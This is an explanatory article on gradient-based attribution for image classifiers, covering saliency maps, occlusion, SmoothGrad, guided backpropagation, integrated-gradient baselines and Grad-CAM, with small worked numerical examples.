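# Gradient saliency and integrated gradients: from textbook image explanations to circuits in language models

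## What does it mean to attribute a network's output to its inputs?

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output, such as the score it gives a photograph for the label "dog". An attribution is a number that represents how much one part of the input contributed to that output. Gradient methods compute attributions from derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as the input changes. For a photograph, the result is a saliency map, a heatmap with one attribution for every pixel or region.

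Textbooks and courses, such as Molnar's chapter *Saliency Maps* and Bau's course notes *Salience Maps* (2024), teach gradient attribution methods on image classifiers. Researchers later applied the same formulas inside language models to estimate the result of activation patching, an experiment that replaces one internal value with its value from another run.

### From pixels to a class score

A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The weights come from training on labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards.

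Zeiler and Fergus (2013) set out to explain a typical image classifier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The early layers slide small learned filters across the picture and record how strongly each location matches each filter. The last layers combine these records into one number for each of 1,000 classes.

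The nonlinear function in this network is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit passes a positive sum through unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. A network made only of weighted sums and ReLU units is therefore piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network behaves like one weighted sum of its inputs. Complications arise when a unit switches, because the weights in that sum change.

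A classification network gives each class a score, or logit. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution methods usually explain the score because, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. If there are only two classes and both score 2, each has a probability of 50%. If one score then falls to 0, the other class's probability rises to 88%, even though its own score hasn't changed. An explanation of the probability would therefore mix evidence for the class with evidence against its rival.

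### The gradient and the backward pass

The gradient of a class score S with respect to the input is a list of partial derivatives, one for every input number:

gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Each gᵢ is the rate at which S changes when xᵢ alone changes very slightly. If gᵢ is 6, raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.06.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the derivatives used in training, also computes the gradient with respect to the inputs. It runs the network forward once, keeps the intermediate values, and applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. One could instead estimate the gradient by changing each input in turn and rerunning the network, but with n inputs that takes n + 1 runs, or 150,529 for the picture above. The estimates would also be inexact, because a large change misses the local slope and rounding error distorts the result of a tiny one.

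A network with two inputs is enough to see the steps. Let it have two ReLU units and one score:

A = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
B = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
S = 3A + 5B

At the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the forward pass gives A = 3, B = 0 and S = 9. The backward pass starts at the score, whose derivative is 3 with respect to A and 5 with respect to B. Each ReLU unit passes the derivative back if it was on and replaces it with zero if it was off, so the 3 is unchanged and the 5 becomes 0. Multiplying by the weights that lead back to the inputs gives 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × (−1) = −3 for x₂, so the gradient at this input is (6, −3).

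Calculating the gradient backwards from a single score takes less computation than calculating it forwards from the input, because the backward calculation carries one list of numbers from layer to layer, while the forward one would need a separate list for each of the 150,528 inputs. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) therefore gives the rule that one should differentiate backwards when a function has more inputs than outputs. The entire gradient then takes a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function once, however many inputs there are. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the work of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, gives the usual English name for this result, the cheap gradient principle.

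Attribution holds the weights fixed and uses derivatives with respect to the input, whereas training uses derivatives with respect to the weights. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) points out that both come from the same backward pass. Anyone who can train a network therefore already has the tools to compute the input derivatives. Fleuret's lecture *Visualizing the processing in the input* does this in three lines of code.

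### The first-order Taylor expansion

The gradient describes tiny changes, but one can use it to forecast larger ones. The forecast is the first-order Taylor expansion. In words, the score at a nearby input is roughly the score at the present input plus, for each input number, its gradient times the distance it moved. If dᵢ is the distance that xᵢ moves, the formula is

S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

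Simonyan and colleagues motivate gradient saliency with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but near any given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels.

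As x₂ rises from 1 in the small network, the expansion is exact until x₂ overtakes x₁ and unit B switches on. If x₂ rises to 1.5, the expansion predicts a score of 9 − 3 × 0.5 = 7.5, and a rerun gives exactly 7.5. If x₂ rises to 3, the expansion predicts 9 − 3 × 2 = 3, but the true score is 8. The backward pass had put a zero at B, so the gradient at the starting point did not include B's weight of 5. Later gradient methods either use this expansion unchanged or try to correct its error for large input changes.

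### Occlusion: cover a patch and run the network again

A more direct way to learn how much a part of a picture matters is to take it away. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image, reran the classifier at every position, and recorded the probability of the correct class. The attribution of a patch is the drop in output:

output for the original image − output with the patch covered

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" tests a classifier by covering parts of three photographs with a gray square. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound with people, the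 strongest feature map responded to faces, but the correct classification depended on the dog. Three examples can't establish how the classifier works in general, but the car and the hound show that strong activity inside a network can be a poor guide to what the output depends on. This is a good reason to measure the effect on the output directly.

The great merit of occlusion is that it measures the network's response directly, without a linear approximation. But parts of the experiment are arbitrary. Bau asks why one should use a grey square and not a blur or a circle. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), repeated the test on one image with squares of different sizes, and only the larger ones produced maps that centred on the main subject. A picture with a grey hole in it may also be unlike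 anything in the training data, and the score could fall for that reason alone.

The method also requires one run of the network for each position of the patch. Fleuret demonstrates it with a square of 32 by 32 pixels that moves two pixels at a time, which takes 97 × 97 = 9,409 runs on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Ancona and colleagues mention a method of this kind that took up to hours for a single image. According to Bau, researchers turned to gradients for speed, since one backward pass covers every pixel. However, gradients lack the direct link to an observed change in the output.

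### Two questions that a map can answer

A gradient measures something different from occlusion, so it is not just a faster substitute. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. The gradient answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", but someone who wants an explanation is usually asking the more basic question "what makes this image a car?"

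Put more generally, a map may answer either of these:

- Would a small change here alter the score? Gradient-only methods answer this.
- How is the difference between this output and the output for some reference input shared out among the parts of the input? Methods that compare with a baseline answer this.

Ancona and colleagues have an example with money in which the answers conflict. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

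C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The investor has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, so the model predicts $115,000. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar is worth almost ten times as much in x₂, which makes x₂ the more important input by this measure. But x₁ supplies 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 of the prediction and x₂ only 10 × 1,000 = $10,000, which makes x₁ more than ten times as important. The model is linear, so both calculations are exact and neither ranking is a mistake. The investor can use the gradient to decide where to put the next dollar and the products to see where the predicted capital comes from.

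The products are an example of gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the input or by the input minus a baseline. In the investment example, the baseline is an investor who has put in nothing.

This distinction has several names. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient-only methods "local" and the others "global". *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which deals with text models, uses "sensitivity" for what the gradient measures and "saliency" for the effect of each input word on the prediction. Confusingly, the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues show the gradient, so they count as sensitivity in that vocabulary. The formula is a safer guide than the name. If it contains a difference from a reference input, the map measures effects relative to a baseline. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) places occlusion in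 this group, since the grey patch serves as the reference for the region it covers.

The right question depends on the use. Someone looking for the smallest change that would fool a classifier needs the gradient. Ancona and colleagues favour comparison with a baseline for explaining a prediction already made. The investment example supports their view, though this approach requires someone to choose the baseline.

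### Baseline and completeness

A baseline is the reference input against which a method measures its attributions. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using one by the way people assign blame. People judge whether something is a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents its absence. For images, the baseline is commonly a black image, but it can also be a blurred copy of the input or the average of the training data. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a baseline as an uninformative input to which the model assigns a score near zero.

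Once there is a baseline x′, there is a definite quantity to divide, the difference S(x) − S(x′). Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to exactly this difference:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = S(x) − S(x′)

The investment shares satisfy completeness, since 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000 and the baseline output is zero. The gradient entries add up to only 11.05, so they don't satisfy it. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call completeness the closest thing the field has to a universal target.

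Occlusion scores generally don't add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. In the small network from before, the output is 9 at the input (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the scores would have to add up to 9. Setting one input at a time to zero is the equivalent of covering a patch.

| | Value | Gradient | Gradient × input | Drop when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
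| x₁ | 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| x₂ | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Sum | | | 9 | 1 |

The drops add up to 1 because removing x₁ also switches on unit B, which adds 5 to the new score and offsets much of the loss. The gradient × input values add up to 9, the original score. Montavon and colleagues show that this equality holds for ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add to their weighted sums. It can fail in networks that have them.

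Completeness is a weak test of an attribution method. A method that assigned the whole difference in output to the top left pixel of every picture would pass. Completeness also doesn't determine which baseline to use, and that choice can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), the two inputs play identical roles, so a symmetric method gives each of them ½. With the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, so x₂ receives 1 and x₁ receives 0. Both sets of attributions are complete, and each is correct for its own baseline.

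## What does the plain gradient show, and what does SmoothGrad change?

The simplest gradient map, called the plain or vanilla gradient, shows the gradient of the class score, with no baseline. It takes little compute, but the maps look grainy, and the gradient can be zero for inputs that clearly matter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, which removes much of the grain but leaves most of the misleading zeros.

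### How to make a plain gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues made their maps in four steps:

1. Run the network forward on the image and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Backpropagate from that class's score to the image, which gives a derivative for every colour value.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. Give each pixel the largest of its three absolute values.

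A pixel with derivatives of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue therefore gets an attribution of 0.7. Simonyan and colleagues repeated the steps on ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image and averaged the results, so these early maps were already somewhat smoothed.

They also checked whether the maps could locate objects, using a network that had learned from class labels alone. They took the pixels in the top 5% of the map as samples of the object and those in the bottom 30% as samples of the background. A colour segmentation algorithm then extended the two regions, and they drew a box around the object region. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object positions. The gradient evidently carries some information about where an object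 is, although the colour segmentation also contributed to the result.

Step 3 discards the gradient's sign, which shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that whether to discard it depends on the images. Handwritten digits in the MNIST data set are always white on black, so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. In photographs, the sign depends on the background. A dark ball in front of a bright wall gives negative gradients, and a white ball in front of a dark wall gives positive ones. Absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest and would otherwise leave the map almost entirely black.

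One must also choose between the class score and the probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the score, partly because of a separate experiment in which they generated artificial images to maximise one or the other, and the probability gave poorer pictures. The calculus points to another problem with probabilities. The gradient of the logarithm of a class's probability P꜀ is

∂ log P꜀/∂x = ∂S꜀/∂x − (P₁ ∂S₁/∂x + P₂ ∂S₂/∂x + …)

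When the network is almost certain of class c, P꜀ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the terms on the right nearly cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the map then consists of tiny values that any disturbance can swamp. But they also object to the score, as discussed below.

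### Three rules for passing a signal back through a ReLU

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation differ from the plain gradient only in how they treat ReLU units. Let z be a unit's input on the forward pass and r the signal it receives from the layer above on the backward pass. The table applies each method's rule to three units.

| Method | Passes r back if | z = 1, r = 0.4 | z = 2, r = −0.5 | z = −1, r = 1.1 |
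|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | r > 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and r > 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Only the plain gradient is a derivative. In the previous section's two-unit network, S = 3A + 5B with A = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and B = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the gradient at (2, 1) was (6, −3). Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 does lower the score, from 9 to 8.7. DeconvNet lets the 5 through unit B even though B is off, which gives 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 for x₁ and −3 + 5 = 2 for x₂. These values wrongly suggest that x₂ is the more important input and that it supports the score.

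Zeiler and Fergus designed DeconvNet to run a network in reverse, from the activity of one unit back to an image. Simonyan and colleagues later showed that the result matches backpropagation except at the ReLU units. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two methods' ReLU rules into guided backpropagation. Their network had no max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region. DeconvNet relies on a record of where those values were, and without it the images for higher layers had no recognisable structure. Guided backpropagation produced sharp images with or without the record.

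Springenberg and colleagues judged these images by eye, but sharpness is poor evidence that a map explains the network. According to *Saliency Maps*, guided backpropagation failed a test of whether maps depend on the model and its training data. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) note in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation can also miss inputs that count against the class, because they discard negative signals.

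### Saturation

A function is saturated where it is flat, so that small changes to the input have no effect although a larger change would. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that amounts to

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

At the input (1, 1), the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so y = 1. At (0, 0), the ReLU outputs 1, so y = 0. The two inputs together are responsible for the output at (1, 1), but the gradient there is (0, 0) because the ReLU is off and blocks the backward signal.

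DeconvNet and guided backpropagation also return zero, because the signal that reaches the ReLU from above is −1. Occlusion fails too if it removes one input at a time, since either input alone keeps y at 1. A classifier that can recognise an animal from either its head or its tail would behave similarly on a picture that shows both.

The zeros are correct derivatives, since no small change at (1, 1) alters the output. They mislead only if a reader takes a zero to mean that the input did not contribute.

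### Gradient × input

Gradient × input, which divided up the investor's predicted capital in the previous section, gives each input the attribution

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order Taylor estimate of the change in output when an input is set to zero. Setting xᵢ to zero changes it by −xᵢ, so the score is predicted to drop by gᵢxᵢ. Gradient × input therefore approximates occluding one input at a time, with zero as the replacement value, and takes little compute.

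The estimate is only as accurate as the linear approximation. In the saturated network, it is 1 × 0 = 0 for both inputs, so multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help. The estimate can also be much too large. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the attribution are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so x gets an attribution of 10.1. The attribution is too large by 10 because it leaves out the constant −10.

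Smilkov and colleagues describe two side effects of the multiplication on images. The maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the picture, because an edge between black and white pixels leaves an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. And if black has the value 0, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0, so a map could never highlight a black ball on a white background. The product still makes sense for dividing up the score of a linear model, as in the investment example.

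### SmoothGrad: average over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes a map, repeats this many times and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Here M is the map from any gradient method, usually the plain gradient, and each ε is a new sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every colour value. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with 5% to 20% noise and about 50 samples. With 50 samples, SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map, but far less than the thousands of runs that fine-grained occlusion requires.

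SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred class score, whose value at x is the average of the original score over noisy copies of x. This works because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. Sarpong and Commey add that SmoothGrad inherits its formal properties from the blurred model, but these do not include completeness.

A function of one variable shows what the blur removes:

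f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x)

The ripple never moves f by more than 0.01, so f is practically x, with a slope of 1. But its derivative is 1 + 2 cos(200x), which swings between −1 and 3, so the plain gradient at any one point is nearly useless for predicting how f changes when x moves by 0.1. With noise of σ = 0.1, the cosine averages out almost perfectly and the blurred function has a slope of 1. An average of 50 samples will typically be within about 0.2 of that slope. Halving the remaining error takes four times as many samples, which is why adding samples brings diminishing returns.

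The same calculation shows why SmoothGrad does not fix saturation. In the saturated network, the derivative with respect to each input is 1 when x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1. SmoothGrad's average gradient is therefore the probability that noise pushes the sum from 2 to below 1.

| Noise σ on each input | Average gradient at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
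| 1 | 0.24 |

If the inputs range from 0 to 1, the recommended noise is 0.1 to 0.2, and the gradient will almost certainly be zero at every one of 50 samples. Noise of 1 reveals the slope, but it is as large as the inputs' whole range and would obscure a photograph. Even then, the two attributions add up to 0.48 instead of the difference of 1. SmoothGrad can detect a nearby slope. At (0.6, 0.6), where the sum is only 0.2 above the threshold, noise of 0.15 gives an average gradient of 0.17. Integrated gradients detect the distant slope because they average gradients along a path that starts at the baseline.

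The noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. If values run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.95 will exceed 1 in more than a third of the copies when the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the grain that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples. To avoid them, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps the noisy images within the valid range.

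Smilkov and colleagues compared methods by eye on 200 images, using the Inception v3 network. They found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and the improvement was greatest when the object had a uniform background. They also acknowledge that they had no ground truth to check the maps against. A map that looks right to a person may match the person's idea of the object better than it matches the network's computation.

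### Why are raw gradients noisy?

Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the grain comes from "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". As evidence, they moved from one image to another that looked identical and tracked a single pixel's derivatives along the way. The derivatives changed greatly, while the classification stayed correct throughout. The researchers left open whether the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision.

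Differentiation makes such ripples more prominent. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) breaks the network's function down into waves of different frequencies. In a high-frequency wave, the output goes up and down many times as a pixel value changes. The derivative multiplies each wave by its frequency, so fast ripples dominate the gradient even if they barely affect the output. In the example above, the factor of 200 turns a ripple of 0.01 into a swing of 2. Noise, by contrast, suppresses the fast waves.

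Together, the two effects favour a band of frequencies in between. For a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, the weight on frequency ω is proportional to

ω² exp(−8π²σ²ω²)

This is largest at ω = 1/(2√2 πσ), so doubling the noise halves the frequency that counts most. The noise level therefore determines which features of the function the map shows, as well as how clean it looks. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that changing σ can make maps of this kind contradict each other. Anyone who tunes σ until the map looks plausible risks choosing the explanation they expected. Mehrpanah et al. propose either choosing σ by a fixed rule or combining maps made at many noise levels.

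Calling the ripples noise is a little misleading if they belong to the function. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in their activation function, which was either ReLU or a smooth curve without ReLU's sharp corner, and measured graininess by the map's average spatial frequency. On Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs, the plain gradient's average frequency was 0.390 (in scaled units) for the ReLU network and 0.202 for the smooth one. SmoothGrad lowered the ReLU network's figure only to 0.286. Changing the activation function therefore removed more grain than averaging did, which is strong evidence that much of the grain originates in the network.

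SmoothGrad therefore explains a different function from the one the network computes. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues call the difference between the plain and SmoothGrad gradients the explanation gap, and estimate it from the change in average frequency. The estimated gap was 0.104 for the small ReLU network, but only 0.017 for ResNet50 (a standard deep convolutional network) and 0.001 for a vision transformer. SmoothGrad hardly changed the graininess of the maps for the last two models. However, this estimate can miss differences between maps, because two maps can have the same average frequency and still highlight different pixels.

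The blurred function is a poor substitute for the original when studying attacks that fool a classifier with tiny changes, because such attacks exploit the ripples. The blurred slope is usually the better guide to the effect of a visible change to the picture, as it was for f(x).

### Do large gradients mark the pixels that matter?

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes pixels with large gradients as those the network is "looking at". Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested a version of this claim. They ranked the pixels in each image by gradient size and made two data sets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked. They then trained a new network on each. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

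For simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the pixels with the largest gradients were the more useful ones. On small pictures of clothing, ranking pixels by gradient was no better than ranking them at random. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful whenever the data sets kept less than 40% of the pixels. The retrained networks could have learned something from the pattern of missing pixels, so this experiment alone is not conclusive.

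Shah and colleagues built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which the informative region of each image is known. One half of the image, equally likely to be the top or the bottom, contains a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the class. The other half contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradient maps highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit.

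Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, where the map for one image highlights places that hold the evidence in other images. They proved that it occurs in an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer, trained on data whose signal can appear in any of several positions. In this network, the gradient is equally large at every position that could hold the signal and zero everywhere else.

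Leakage makes sense because a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes in the input. A network that has learned to look for digits in both halves will respond to a small change in either half. The gradient correctly measures this sensitivity, but it does not show which half supplied the evidence in this image. In the simplest version of the idealised data, every position without the signal is exactly zero, so gradient × input would remove the leak. That is not guaranteed on BlockMNIST, where the uninformative half is not blank.

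### Cleaner maps from different training

In the same experiments, networks with adversarial training did much better. This training uses images altered to increase the network's error as much as possible within a fixed limit. The gradients of these networks highlighted informative pixels on all four photographic data sets and only the digit on BlockMNIST.

The first-order expansion suggests why the maps also become sparse, with few bright pixels. If every pixel may move by at most ε, the largest change in the score is approximately

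ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

In the two-unit network with ε = 0.1, this is 0.1 × (6 + 3) = 0.9. Training against such changes penalises the sum of the absolute gradients, and penalties of this form tend to push many entries to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using an objective closely related to adversarial training. In the limit of ever more data and units and an ever smaller ε, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one with the smallest combination of average absolute gradient and complexity. The proof does not cover deep networks, though sparse maps appear there too.

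Sparse maps are not always dependable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training gives sharper but sometimes brittle explanations, and that smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training made the explanations more coherent. Retraining also produces a different classifier, so someone who has to explain a decision by the old network can't simply use the new network's map.

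### Gradients as a picture of the data

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that the gradient of a class score may have little to do with how the network tells classes apart. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so one can add the same function to every score without changing any probability. Take a classifier with two classes and three inputs:

S₁ = x₁
S₂ = x₂

The gradient of S₁ is (1, 0, 0). Adding 10x₃ to both scores leaves every prediction the same, but the gradient of S₁ becomes (1, 0, 10), so x₃ appears to be by far the most important input.

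This proves that the gradient of a single score can mislead, but not that it does so in ordinary networks, where nobody has added such a function. Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why the maps of ordinary networks look as sensible as they do. They hypothesize that a classifier contains an implicit model of how images in each class look. If we read the exponential of a class score as the relative likelihood of an image within that class, the gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class. A map would then highlight a dog because the classifier has learned what dogs look like, whether or not the highlighted parts distinguish dogs from cats.

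They tested the hypothesis on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks whose implicit model fitted the data better or worse. Improving the fit made the maps clearer but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. Worsening the fit made the maps noisier. A penalty on the size of the gradient also gave clear maps and reduced accuracy only to 76.6%.

In another experiment, they used each network's maps to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. The ordinary network was more accurate when the pixels were chosen using maps from the network with the better fit or the one with the gradient penalty than when they were chosen using its own maps. Since other networks' maps worked better than its own, a good part of what those maps show is probably the structure of the images that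 the networks all learned from.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of single class scores to interpret classifiers. Their algebraic objection doesn't apply to the difference between two scores, because any function added to both cancels out. In the example, the gradient of S₁ − S₂ is (1, −1, 0) before and after the change.

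## How does Grad-CAM find the image regions behind a class score?

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops the backward pass at a late layer of the network instead of continuing to the pixels. This makes the map coarse but much more dependent on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compare maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for both animals, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer".

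### Feature maps and position

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly each location matches the filter. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in later layers respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects.

Most networks gradually shrink the grids by merging neighbouring cells. VGG-16, a standard image classifier, turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a set of 14 by 14 maps by its last convolutional layer. Each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, although it also responds to the area around that block. The top left cell still describes the top left of the picture. The fully connected layers that follow mix all the cells together, which destroys this arrangement. The last convolutional layer therefore represents the most complex patterns that can still be matched to a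 place in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues tried earlier layers, the maps located objects less well.

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM is designed for networks that average each final feature map into one number and compute each class score as a weighted sum of these averages. To make a heatmap for a class, CAM applies that class's weights to the maps themselves and adds them together. The heatmap's cells add up to the class score, apart from a constant factor and any bias term.

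CAM requires a network to end in a particular way, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers of other networks and retrain them. Grad-CAM works on these networks unchanged because it gets its weights from gradients.

### The algorithm

1. Run the network forward on the image and choose a class with score S.
2. Backpropagate from S to the chosen layer, which gives a derivative for every cell of every feature map.
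3. Average the derivatives over each map. The average for map Aₖ is its weight, αₖ.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Apply ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between cells.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to

L = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₙAₙ)

Suppose the layer has two maps of 2 by 2 cells, with weights of 0.5 and −1.

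| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | 0.5 × A₁ − 1 × A₂ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Only the top-left cell remains, with a value of 2. On a real image, step 6 would turn this cell into a blob with smooth edges, which come from the interpolation and carry no information about the network.

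Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes. Removing it raised the error rate in an object localisation test from 59.7% to 75.0%. To find regions that count against a class, they reverse the sign of the gradients before step 3, which in this example would leave only the bottom right.

### What the averaging discards

Step 3 averages all the derivatives of a map into one number, so Grad-CAM gives a pattern the same weight everywhere, even though the pattern may raise the score in one place and lower it in another. Bau remarks that the averaging has no simple theoretical justification but works well in practice.

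Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave the averaging out. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds up the maps:

HiResCAM at a cell = sum over k of (Aₖ × ∂S/∂Aₖ at that cell)

The two methods can disagree completely. In the table below, the derivatives for the example's maps still average to 0.5 and −1.

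| Cell | A₁ | ∂S/∂A₁ | A₂ | ∂S/∂A₂ | Grad-CAM before ReLU | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Suppose the rest of the network is a single weighted sum without a bias. The derivatives are then its weights, and the score is 4 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The whole score comes from the bottom right, but Grad-CAM highlights the top left, where erasing the activation would not change the score.

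Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact in this sense when applied to the last convolutional layer of any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. The cells of its map then add up to the class score minus the bias, so they satisfy completeness with zero activation as the baseline. In networks that average each feature map before the final layer, such as ResNets and DenseNets, the derivative is the same at every cell of a feature map. Grad-CAM therefore loses nothing by averaging the derivatives, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps after rescaling.

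Neither guarantee applies to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16 classifies a picture of a dog beside a book as "greyhound", and Grad-CAM highlights only the area around the book. The map alone doesn't show whether the network used the book or the averaging caused Grad-CAM to highlight the wrong region.

The second possibility occurs in practice. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image. Grad-CAM and most related methods still gave positive attributions there. The unpooled product avoids this error because a cell that can't affect the score has a derivative of zero.

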